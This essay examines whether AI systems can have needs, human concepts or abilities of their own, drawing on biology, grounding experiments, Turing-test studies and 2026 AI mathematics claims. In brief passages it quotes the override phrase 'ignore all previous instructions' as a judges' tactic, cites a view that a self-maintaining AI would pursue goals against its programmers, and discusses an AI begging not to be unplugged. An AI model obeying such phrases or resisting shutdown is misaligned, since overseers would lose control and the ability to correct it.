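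His argument is more convincing when applied to humanlike intelligence. Human judgement includes deciding which problems are worth solving, and Bruiger points out that this is a different skill from solving them. People plausibly make such decisions partly because they get hungry, fall ill and have limited time. A machine without needs might give excellent advice about these things but have no stake in them, which also worried Haugeland.

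Needs are clearly not enough for human judgement, however. An oyster has them, and it has no view on which problems are worth solving.

### Is it the organisation or the material?

Functionalists hold that something is a mind, or a living thing, because of how it is organised, not what it is made of. Cars, planes and roller skates are all means of transport though they share few parts, and functionalists think minds could similarly be made of different materials. Critics usually reply that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so a simulation of a living thing isn't alive and has no needs.

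Jaeger is closer to functionalism than one might expect. He says that the difference between living and non-living matter is one of "organization rather than composition", since organisms are made of ordinary chemical elements. He also accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis. The mathematician John von Neumann designed self-reproducing patterns on a grid of simple cells, and some other programs can rewrite their own rules.

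Jaeger still excludes computers because engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can. A cell reads its DNA using machinery that consists largely of proteins, and it makes those proteins by reading its DNA, whereas no program manufactures the chip it runs on. This objection applies to the way people build computers now, not to silicon itself. Jaeger allows that a machine could in principle overcome it by generating its own hardware, although he thinks this would need new materials and a new kind of computing.

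The rainstorm reply applies to some simulations better than others. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. Need is like wetness, because a rat in a computer model doesn't starve when its "energy" variable reaches zero. Solving problems is more like adding. So even if the critics of functionalism are right that a simulated organism needs nothing, they could be wrong that this prevents it from being intelligent.

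Bishop and Nasuto go further than Jaeger. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system closed if its own activity produces and maintains all its components. Bishop and Nasuto say Rosen's student Aloisius Louie later proved mathematically that a system either has this closure completely or doesn't have it at all. They conclude that gradually adding mechanical parts could not produce it.

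But gradual work can still produce an all-or-nothing property. A necklace is either closed or open, and a jeweller closes it by adding one link at a time until the last link joins the ends. Life seems to have begun somewhat like this. Rennard notes that in the main modern theories, living things emerged gradually from non-living chemistry, and he criticises autopoiesis because a system can't be half autopoietic. If chemistry produced life in small steps, Louie's result can't show that engineers never will. At most it shows that a machine with nearly all the right parts would still lack closure.

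Bishop and Nasuto also answer Ryota Kanai, a functionalist who holds that a system's real causal organisation matters, not the labels an observer gives its states. They object that two systems could share the same causal organisation while only one has a metabolism, and so only one has anything at stake. It is hard to see how this is possible, since a system with a metabolism falls apart if its metabolism stops working. That is a causal difference, so the two systems don't have the same causal organisation unless "organisation" covers only their information processing.

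In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin, a Tufts University biologist who looks for memory and problem-solving in cells and tissues, rejects the search for a sharp line between living things and machines. He complains that people who say living things are not machines rarely explain whether they mean twentieth-century machines, today's, or anything engineers could ever build. He asks what they would say about a creature that was half human cells and half circuitry. He also asks why only evolution should be able to make minds, when engineers can use trial and error as evolution did.

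Levin proposes that words like "machine" and "goal" are suggestions about how to deal with a system. A mechanic rewires a clock, an engineer resets a thermostat, and a trainer rewards a dog. Levin argues that researchers should find out by experiment which approach works on a given system.

Levin's proposal is good advice for a laboratory, and his hybrids are a serious problem for anyone who thinks the boundary between organisms and machines is obvious. But two things can be clearly different even if the change from one to the other is gradual. A bacterium has to repair itself or die, and a laptop doesn't, even if something in between is hard to classify. We also can't use the proposal to find out where a goal came from. The best way to predict what a guided missile will do is to ask what its target is, whether or not an officer chose that target.

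He does give one reason to doubt the intent claim. He thinks people who have built something and know its parts tend to overestimate how well they know what it can do, even when it is a simple algorithm. If he is right, the makers of a thing may not know what it will do, let alone have intended it.

### Could engineers build a machine with needs?

Engineers have tried to give machines something like needs since the mid-twentieth century. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They moved around the floor on battery power and every so often stopped to recharge.

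Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, asks whether such machines have a metabolism. Her question is about what counts as alive, but her answer also helps with what counts as intelligent. In the weakest sense, having a metabolism just means depending on energy, which would include the biologist Tom Ray's digital "creatures", strings of code that copied themselves and competed for computer memory. In a stronger sense, each individual has its own store of energy and uses it up by acting. The tortoises qualify, but a simulated rat with an "energy level" doesn't, because its energy is only a number.

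Boden thinks biologists normally mean something stronger still. An organism also uses energy to build and maintain its own body, and it converts, stores and budgets that energy through interlocking chemical processes. The tortoises fail this test because their bodies existed before they did anything. Ray's creatures also fail because they have no bodies to maintain.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a new class of robots based on *homeostasis*, an organism's ability to keep its internal conditions, such as temperature, within the range it can survive. They suggested using soft materials with many sensors, so that a robot could register the state of its own body and act to protect it. They hoped such a machine might come to care about what it did, but they were proposing research and had not built a robot that cared.

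Regulating an internal variable isn't enough. Suppose a robot's program sets a target battery charge of 80. The robot gains a point for each unit it moves closer to the target and loses one for each unit it moves further away. At a charge of 50, it would gain 25 points by charging to 75 but lose 5 by sweeping the floor until the charge dropped to 45, so it goes to the charger, as if it were hungry. If an engineer changes the target to 10, the same robot gains points by driving in circles until its battery is nearly flat. A doctor can't reset a patient to thrive at a body temperature of 20 degrees, because the limits on body temperature come from what keeps a body working.

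A body that can be damaged would improve on this, because some of the limits would then be real. A robot tortoise does stop when its battery runs flat, but it doesn't fall apart, and someone can recharge it a week later.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term *mortal computation* for computing in which the software can't outlive its hardware. Ordinary software is "immortal" because people can copy it to another machine and run it there. In a mortal computer, what the system has learned depends on the physical details of one device, so that learning is lost when the device fails.

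The usual reason to build a device that computes inside its own memory is to save energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, say that moving data between separate memory chips and a processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it. Such a device avoids much of that energy use. They also claim that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from persisting in an environment that could end one's existence, and they want to build machines oriented towards survival.

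Something can be mortal without needing anything. A sandcastle is unique and the tide will destroy it, but it does nothing to prevent this. A mortal chip might likewise lose everything it had learned without ever having done anything to protect itself. Ororbia and Friston also want their systems to maintain themselves as living things do, but tying the software to the hardware doesn't meet that extra requirement.

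The machines fall short in different ways:

| System | What it has to keep up | What happens if it fails | Who makes its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rat | A number in a program | The program removes it, and anyone can restore it | Programmers |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | The charge in a real battery | It stops until someone recharges it | Its builder |
| Mortal computer | Nothing, unless its designers add something | It loses what it has learned for good | A factory |
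| Living cell | Its own chemistry | It falls apart | The cell |

The simulated rat only imitates need. The tortoise really does need electricity, but only to move around, not to exist. To have needs as a cell does, a robot would have to wear out unless it found materials and rebuilt itself from them. Bruiger adds that an organism's cells can also maintain themselves, while a self-repairing machine might consist of parts that can't. That is true of animals, but a bacterium has needs even though it is a single cell with no smaller living parts.

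A need seems to be real even if engineers designed it. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from simple chemicals, it would have to feed itself like any other bacterium, and it would die if it couldn't. Whether a thing has needs depends on how it works now, not on who made it. Jaeger seems to allow for this, since he predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it artificially, will come out of a biological laboratory.

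The argument from life therefore supports the intent claim, at best, only for machines that don't maintain themselves. These include today's AI systems but not every machine that people could build. Bruiger expects that a truly self-maintaining AI would have goals of its own, which might conflict with its programmer's. Hossaini is worried enough to recommend engineering standards that would stop machines from gathering energy directly from their surroundings. Neither thinks that having human makers would keep such a machine serving human purposes.

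### Being alive and being conscious

A being is *conscious* if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that we should take seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls biological naturalism. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so if he is right, a lifeless machine could become extremely intelligent without ever feeling anything.

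Jaeger is less careful to distinguish agency from consciousness. He says he will focus on agency, but within a few lines he concludes that algorithms cannot become conscious, on the grounds that they have nothing like animal or human cognition. His account of agency doesn't support this conclusion, because he says that bacteria are agents and that agency requires no cognition. He would need separate arguments to show that algorithms lack agency and that they lack consciousness.

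Bishop and Nasuto make a similar jump. They say that hunger matters to a living body, that a system with a metabolism therefore has something at stake, and that this suggests consciousness arises in such systems. They support their view with *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that has no nervous system but learns to stop contracting when something taps it repeatedly, and can pass the memory on to its daughter cells. This is evidence that a cell can learn without a brain, but it doesn't show that only living things can learn or that *Stentor* feels the taps. If having something at stake were enough for consciousness, every bacterium would be conscious, so Bishop and Nasuto need to either accept that or say what else is required.

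In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper explicitly about consciousness, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue that it wouldn't be wrong to unplug an AI that begged to continue existing, because only living things are subjects of experience. They distinguish experience as a felt quality, such as that of seeing red, from experience as the process of living through something, which they say continues even in dreamless sleep. They identify consciousness with this process and treat it as the basis of felt quality.

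By this definition, a machine that isn't alive can't be conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica consider the objection that a machine might have the felt quality of experience without being alive, and reply that we would then need a different word for what it had. But an AI that really was afraid of being unplugged would have the same reason to beg us not to do it, whatever word we used.

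## What do systems trained on human records know about living?

The argument from biography can be tested by experiment. If nobody can acquire human concepts without living a human life, a system that learns only from what people have written should fail on particular concepts. It might do well with "treaty", since most people know about treaties from reading and conversation, but it should do badly with "kick" or "lemony", because people learn these concepts by kicking things and tasting lemons.

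One theoretical reason to expect this is the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words you don't understand. Harnad concluded that at least some words must connect to things through the senses. A language model trained only on text comes close to this case, as Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, because it represents each word by numbers that reflect which other words tend to occur near it.

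Such models still write well. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints built into human language at a large scale produce some of the apparent depth of their output. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether meaning needs grounding, but *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that researchers can measure whether the concepts of an ungrounded system differ from those of a grounded one.

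### Rating a flower

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings by four language models on 18 scales. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven scales measured qualities such as how good or bad a word's meaning is, which aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how strongly people experience something through one of the senses, such as a flower through smell. Five covered actions with a part of the body, such as the legs.

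The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the human participants. When asking how strongly the model experienced something by sensing or moving, the researchers kept getting the reply that it had no biological body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience that thing instead.

They then compared the order of each model's ratings with that of the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives some results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and GPT-4, which also learned from images. Several of the figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

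| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the meaning is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How strongly people experience it by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How strongly people experience it with their feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The four models agreed with people most on the scales unrelated to the body and less on those for the senses and movement, as the argument from biography predicts. However, GPT-4's agreement of 0.58 is well above zero, even though it has no body.

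People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues compared the models with individual participants too. On all seven scales that don't ask about the body, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true for four of the six senses, including taste, and for two of the five parts of the body. None of the other models reached that level for any sense or body part.

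GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on scales related to sight. These include touch, presumably because people can usually see what they touch. Google's Gemini, which also learned from images, improved on the text-only PaLM in a similar way. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

This is fairly weak evidence that the images caused the improvement, because companies change many things between models and publish few details. Xu and colleagues also report that a later text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4.

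The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or concepts of movement may depend on actually moving. Only the second explanation supports the argument from biography. If the first is right, the records have a gap that people could fill by writing more about movement.

### What people born blind know about bananas

Researchers can also learn how much language teaches by studying people born blind. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that the Johns Hopkins neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her team found that people born blind can understand colour in some depth. Since John Locke, many people have thought that they could learn that marigolds are "yellow" only as an arbitrary fact.

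*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports that adults blind from birth understood as well as sighted adults that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why. The blind adults might have heard this about bananas from somebody, so the researchers also asked about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem, and the two groups' judgements still matched. The team suspects that blind people learn this through casual conversation and reading, according to Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021).

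Blind people don't seem to learn what animals look like by memorising descriptions. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Inverse reports that the groups did equally well on most of the tasks but disagreed most about colour. Colour is the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they were relying on what others had told them. The researchers concluded that blind people mainly work out an animal's appearance from other things they know, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

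There are limits to what people can work out this way. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted participants judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

In a later experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 estimated how many colours 60 kinds of manufactured object were likely to have. Blind and sighted participants both expected more colours where colour helps the object do its job, as in a fairytale book but not an instruction manual, and they explained this by what the makers wanted. GPT-4's estimates were similar to theirs, but not identical.

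GPT did worse when it had less to reason from. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a survey that asked which colours go with unfamiliar words and abstract concepts. Colourblind and colour-seeing adults gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent each time but differed considerably from both groups'.

The blindness studies show that a person can understand a good deal about colour without seeing it, but not that anyone could do so without any experience at all. A blind person has peeled and eaten bananas, and has thrown some away after being told they were brown. A language model has only text, and it needs far more of it than a person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a human would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Blind people's success may depend partly on experience that no model has had,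 so we can't assume that a model could learn in the same way.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Some of the gap that Xu and colleagues found when they ran their four models in 2023 has since proved easy to close. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. The examples were human ratings of how 2,358 words relate to the senses and movement. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

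They also compared words by their overall ratings. People's ratings place pasta closer to noodles than to roses, for example, even though pasta and roses both smell. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with people about these similarities from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also raised its score on the English words, to 0.58.

The fine-tuning gave the model no new senses, and a rating for one word doesn't reveal how people experience another. So the model had probably learned much of what it needed from its original training data but wasn't using it to give ratings. The low scores of earlier models may therefore partly reflect a poor grasp of the task rather than missing knowledge.

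Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge, and its ratings hardly improved. They take this to show that what the model learns depends on the form of the task. But they used only 800 questions, compared with nearly 26,000 examples for the English ratings, so the amount of training may also have mattered.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, they asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales covering areas such as the senses, movement, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings. The researchers estimated that inconsistency in the human ratings limited the achievable correlation to about 0.89. Larger models generally did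 better.

In another experiment, they asked people and models what comes to mind for 293 abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensing and acting, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. For each word, they compared how people's and models' answers were spread across the four kinds. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a similar experiment with different words, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.91.

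The models listed many more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. Larger models were not reliably better at answering as people do.

Chlapanis and colleagues blame training that consists of predicting words from other words, and they doubt that more text will solve the problem. They may be right, but another possible cause is that companies train chatbots to answer like a helpful reference work, where an entry on justice doesn't usually mention how angry a child gets about the smaller slice of cake. The models' fairly good ratings suggest that the models have much of this information and leave it out.

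The gap has therefore narrowed for ratings in general, but not for what a model produces when nobody tells it which aspects of a word to consider. The change for the senses is less clear, because an average over 14 scales doesn't show how the largest models do on smell or touch. In two small models from Google's Gemma family, ratings for the senses still fell far short of the human standard.

### Passing for a nineteen-year-old

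Conversation gives a judge more chances to notice that something is missing. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform. In each of the 1,023 games they analysed, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

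The researchers told some of the models to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, use some slang, keep most replies under five words and never end a sentence with a full stop. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used this persona, judges picked it over a real person as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same persona 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. Judges were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, only 23% of the time.

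The persona contained very little information about human life and mostly changed how the model wrote. This suggests that the model had been recognizable as a machine because of its usual writing style, not because it didn't know what people do all day. The same could be true of the lists of associations that Chlapanis and colleagues collected.

The Turing test judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences in half of all games. Questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to catch a machine, though they should work well if a machine can't understand what it hasn't lived through. Judges did better when they said something bizarre to see what would happen, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Not knowing something was one of the best reasons for thinking a witness was human.

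Questions about experience probably failed because thousands of people have written about their hangovers, and a model trained on those accounts can easily complain about one. The format also helped the machine. The median game had only eight messages, and a machine posing as a bored teenager doesn't reveal much in that space. A judge following French's plan would ask fifty to a hundred questions about unconscious associations, and no judge in these games had time for that.

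Shared culture might also help a judge. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a model. Judges' final verdicts were right in 47% of the 36 games, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, judges could still be somewhat better than chance.

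Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. This makes it more relevant to the experience claim than a mathematics exam. Still, seeming like a person for five minutes takes much less than having a person's concepts and judgement.

### Predicting somebody's next choice

People also show judgement in what they choose. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) presents a model of human cognition made by fine-tuning a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments. In one common type of experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, trying to find out which pays better. The model receives a written account of the task and the choices so far, and predicts the next choice.

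Its critics deny that good predictions of this kind make it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that researchers who compare only outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

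Suppose a player switches machines whenever she has lost three times in a row. One model could predict her switches by keeping a count, as she does. Another could have learned that people with her record usually switch at this point, without representing a count. Both would be right every time until something interfered with her counting. If her phone rang and she lost track, the first model could account for her late switch, but the second could do so only if its data included similar interruptions.

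The critics are right that Centaur's success doesn't explain how people choose, but something like human thinking could still go on inside the model. Its makers didn't specify a mechanism, and somebody would have to look inside to find out whether training produced one. Centaur's resemblance to people is also less surprising than GPT-4's, because its makers trained it on human choices to produce that resemblance.

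### Knowing what people mind about

A travel agent may know what worries parents travelling with a baby, and even choose a better hotel than they would, without worrying about the baby's sleep herself. Similarly, a language model's ratings could match people's on every scale without the model caring about anything. Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn was about this lack of concern, so a closer match between ratings wouldn't answer it.

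Poor results wouldn't show that a system lacks concerns, either. A crow can't rate nouns, hold a conversation or follow written instructions in a psychology experiment, yet it clearly minds when another crow takes its food. To find out whether a machine minds about something, researchers would have to look at other evidence, such as what it protects without being asked and what it gives up to do so. Even then, they would need to rule out that it was copying how people behave in stories.

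The experiments count against the argument from biography as it applies to human concepts. Its second premise says that nothing can acquire these concepts without living a human life, but models have acquired at least much of the knowledge that goes with them from text, pictures and ratings. The premise could still be true of human concerns, which the experiments didn't test. When Xu and colleagues asked about smelling a flower, they could get an answer only by asking about human beings, and what the models had learned about that came from people who had smelled flowers and written about it. For reasons like this, some researchers think of language models as cultural technologies, more like libraries than people.

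## Is the ability of an AI system really the ability of the people behind it?

We credit the knowledge in a library's books to the people who wrote them, not to the library. If AI systems are like libraries, then their abilities seem to belong to people. People often support this view with Lovelace's remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do.

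Knowing how to get a result is much less than knowing the result, though. Anyone who learned long multiplication at school knows how to multiply two 100-digit numbers, but hardly anyone could state the product without working it out.

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing took one version of Lovelace's objection to be that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. This reply is weak on its own, since a slamming door also surprises people, and Turing didn't expect it to silence his critics. But he also identified a mistaken assumption behind the objection, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. People have spent centuries, for example, working out the consequences of the rules of chess, which a child can learn in an afternoon.

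Turing's other reply was about learning. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it, so could hardly have ordered each step. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

### Libraries, markets and sheepdogs

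Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give a modern version of Lovelace's view. They argue that large models, like writing, print and internet search, are a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, rather than intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

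Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets. Unlike a library, which gives back what somebody put into it, a market produces a price that summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, though none of them supplied that price or could have worked it out alone. So even if a model is a cultural technology, it may be able to do things that no person can. Farrell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they suggest that models could find patterns in human knowledge that no individual human can see, but they deny that the models are agents.

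The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It grants that AI systems can find solutions their programmers didn't foresee, but says they perform tasks without being able to think. Its reasons are close to the argument from biography, but it adds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

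Even if something is a product of human intelligence, its abilities may not belong to the people who made it. A sheepdog is largely such a product, since shepherds bred its ancestors for generations and then trained it. Yet it can do things with a flock that no shepherd can, and we don't credit the shepherd with those abilities. The Vatican could reply that a sheepdog doesn't have human intelligence either. That is true, and it means that the dog's ability isn't a human one, but it doesn't show that the ability belongs to the people who bred and trained the dog.

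### How human intelligence gets in

Human intelligence enters a trained system in at least three ways, through design, data and feedback, and each explains something different about what the system can do.

Engineers, now with some help from AI systems, choose the network's form, the procedure that adjusts its weights and the amount of computing power. These choices explain why the system can learn and roughly how well, but they explain very little about any particular skill. If engineers train the same design on Finnish text instead of Portuguese, it will write Finnish, even if none of them speaks Finnish. Farrell and colleagues likewise say that the algorithms, though powerful, are fairly simple and are not really the key to the models' success.

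Farrell and colleagues think the key to a language model's ability is people, including those who wrote its training text. That text explains most of the model's knowledge, such as which city is the capital of Peru and how to open a letter of complaint. It also explains some of the model's mistakes. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. This prediction is useful because it identifies where a technology for reorganizing what people have written should reach its limits.

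The third route is human feedback. Companies employ tens of thousands of people to rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. This probably explains much about a chatbot's manners and which of its abilities it shows. But a rater doesn't need to have the ability she is rating. Someone who could never write a good limerick can still pick the better of two, and after ten thousand such choices, the model may write better limericks than she does.

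Users contribute too. Farrell and colleagues stress that people need background knowledge and ingenuity to get useful information out of a model. If a doctor asks a precise question that already contains half the diagnosis, she deserves part of the credit for the answer.

### Programs that teach themselves to play

We can see how much the data and the raters matter by looking at systems that had neither. In *self-play*, a program learns a game by playing against itself. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The program starts with random moves and records which ones tend to lead to wins. After enough games, it will try to leave its opponent with three stones, because whether the opponent takes one or two, it can take the rest. Later it will learn to leave six as well, since it can then always leave three on its next turn.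 Its programmer only had to supply the rules and a way of learning from wins and losses, and might never have noticed that leaving a multiple of three wins.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used self-play to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. It learned to play nearly as well as the best human players, and experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. Tesauro gave the stronger versions some features of the board that people had found useful, so their ability depended partly on human knowledge of the game.

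AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind described in 2017, had less human help. An earlier version of AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random play. After three days it beat that earlier version by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, and it also found new ones that it came to play more often.

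The Go program's designers knew how to build a program that learns Go. Neither they nor anyone else could play like it, so its skill can't be a human skill that somebody passed on. Saying that the skill was already implicit in the rules people gave it makes the mistake Turing described, of thinking that whoever has the rules also has their consequences. By that reasoning, every Go master's skill was implicit in the rules too.

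Self-play works well in games whose rules let a program determine who has won. No such rules determine whether a marriage is good or a tax is fair, so success in these games gives us little evidence about whether a machine could learn human judgement without human examples.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics falls in between. Models can learn from the enormous amount of it that people have written, but a program can also check whether a proof is valid. The one researchers use most is Lean, which takes a proof written as code and rejects any step that doesn't follow.

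Some critics of AI saw a barrier between human and machine ability. Nadin (2018), in *Machine intelligence*, says that people prove theorems, but not mechanically, and that computers can only mimic creativity. He relies on the discovery by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine the truth of every mathematical statement. However, their result doesn't stop a machine from proving a particular statement, and it doesn't show that people can settle every statement.

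A model may succeed at a problem because it has already seen the answer. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to rule this out with First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from their own work. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, credits OpenAI with solving half of them, although OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The mathematicians had already solved the problems themselves, so the ability to solve them already existed among people.

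When an AI system solves an open problem, the ability isn't really that of the people behind it. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart, a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In the summer the company published ten more results from an internal version of its model GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's account, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then put them into a form that software can check.

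In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. People therefore chose both the problems and which results to publish. The company didn't publish its prompts, which makes it harder to know how much they helped the model.

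The largest results also depended on people in other ways. In the same month, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to determine whether the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

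People sometimes dispute who contributed what to a result. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the ability shown in the solution was theirs, because it used their ideas.

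On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. By his account, quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He doesn't yet fully understand the proof, and he warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense.

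Willison (2026) quotes a description of the future the mathematician Terence Tao imagines for mathematics, in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Alpöge's account only partly fits this division, because finding the key steps of a proof is usually creative, as is choosing an approach.

Outsiders have checked some of these results much more than others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* describe errors in the October manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* covers a study of the first Navier–Stokes proof, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* covers the checks on the Riemann proof.

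| Claimed result | What has happened since | What was still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, though its leader thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem | Whether the written paper is a valid second proof |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen others | Many of the results, since verification varies and the independent advisory group hasn't endorsed them |
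| Yang–Mills, first part (OpenAI, October) | Five outside physicists, whom OpenAI convened, declared themselves satisfied | The written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers and found every step valid | Whether the statement in the code is the real hypothesis, which no outsider had reported confirming |

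The last gap matters because Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person has to check that this is the right statement. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was still 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct. There may also be a second proof, as another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft without AI that others are still working through.

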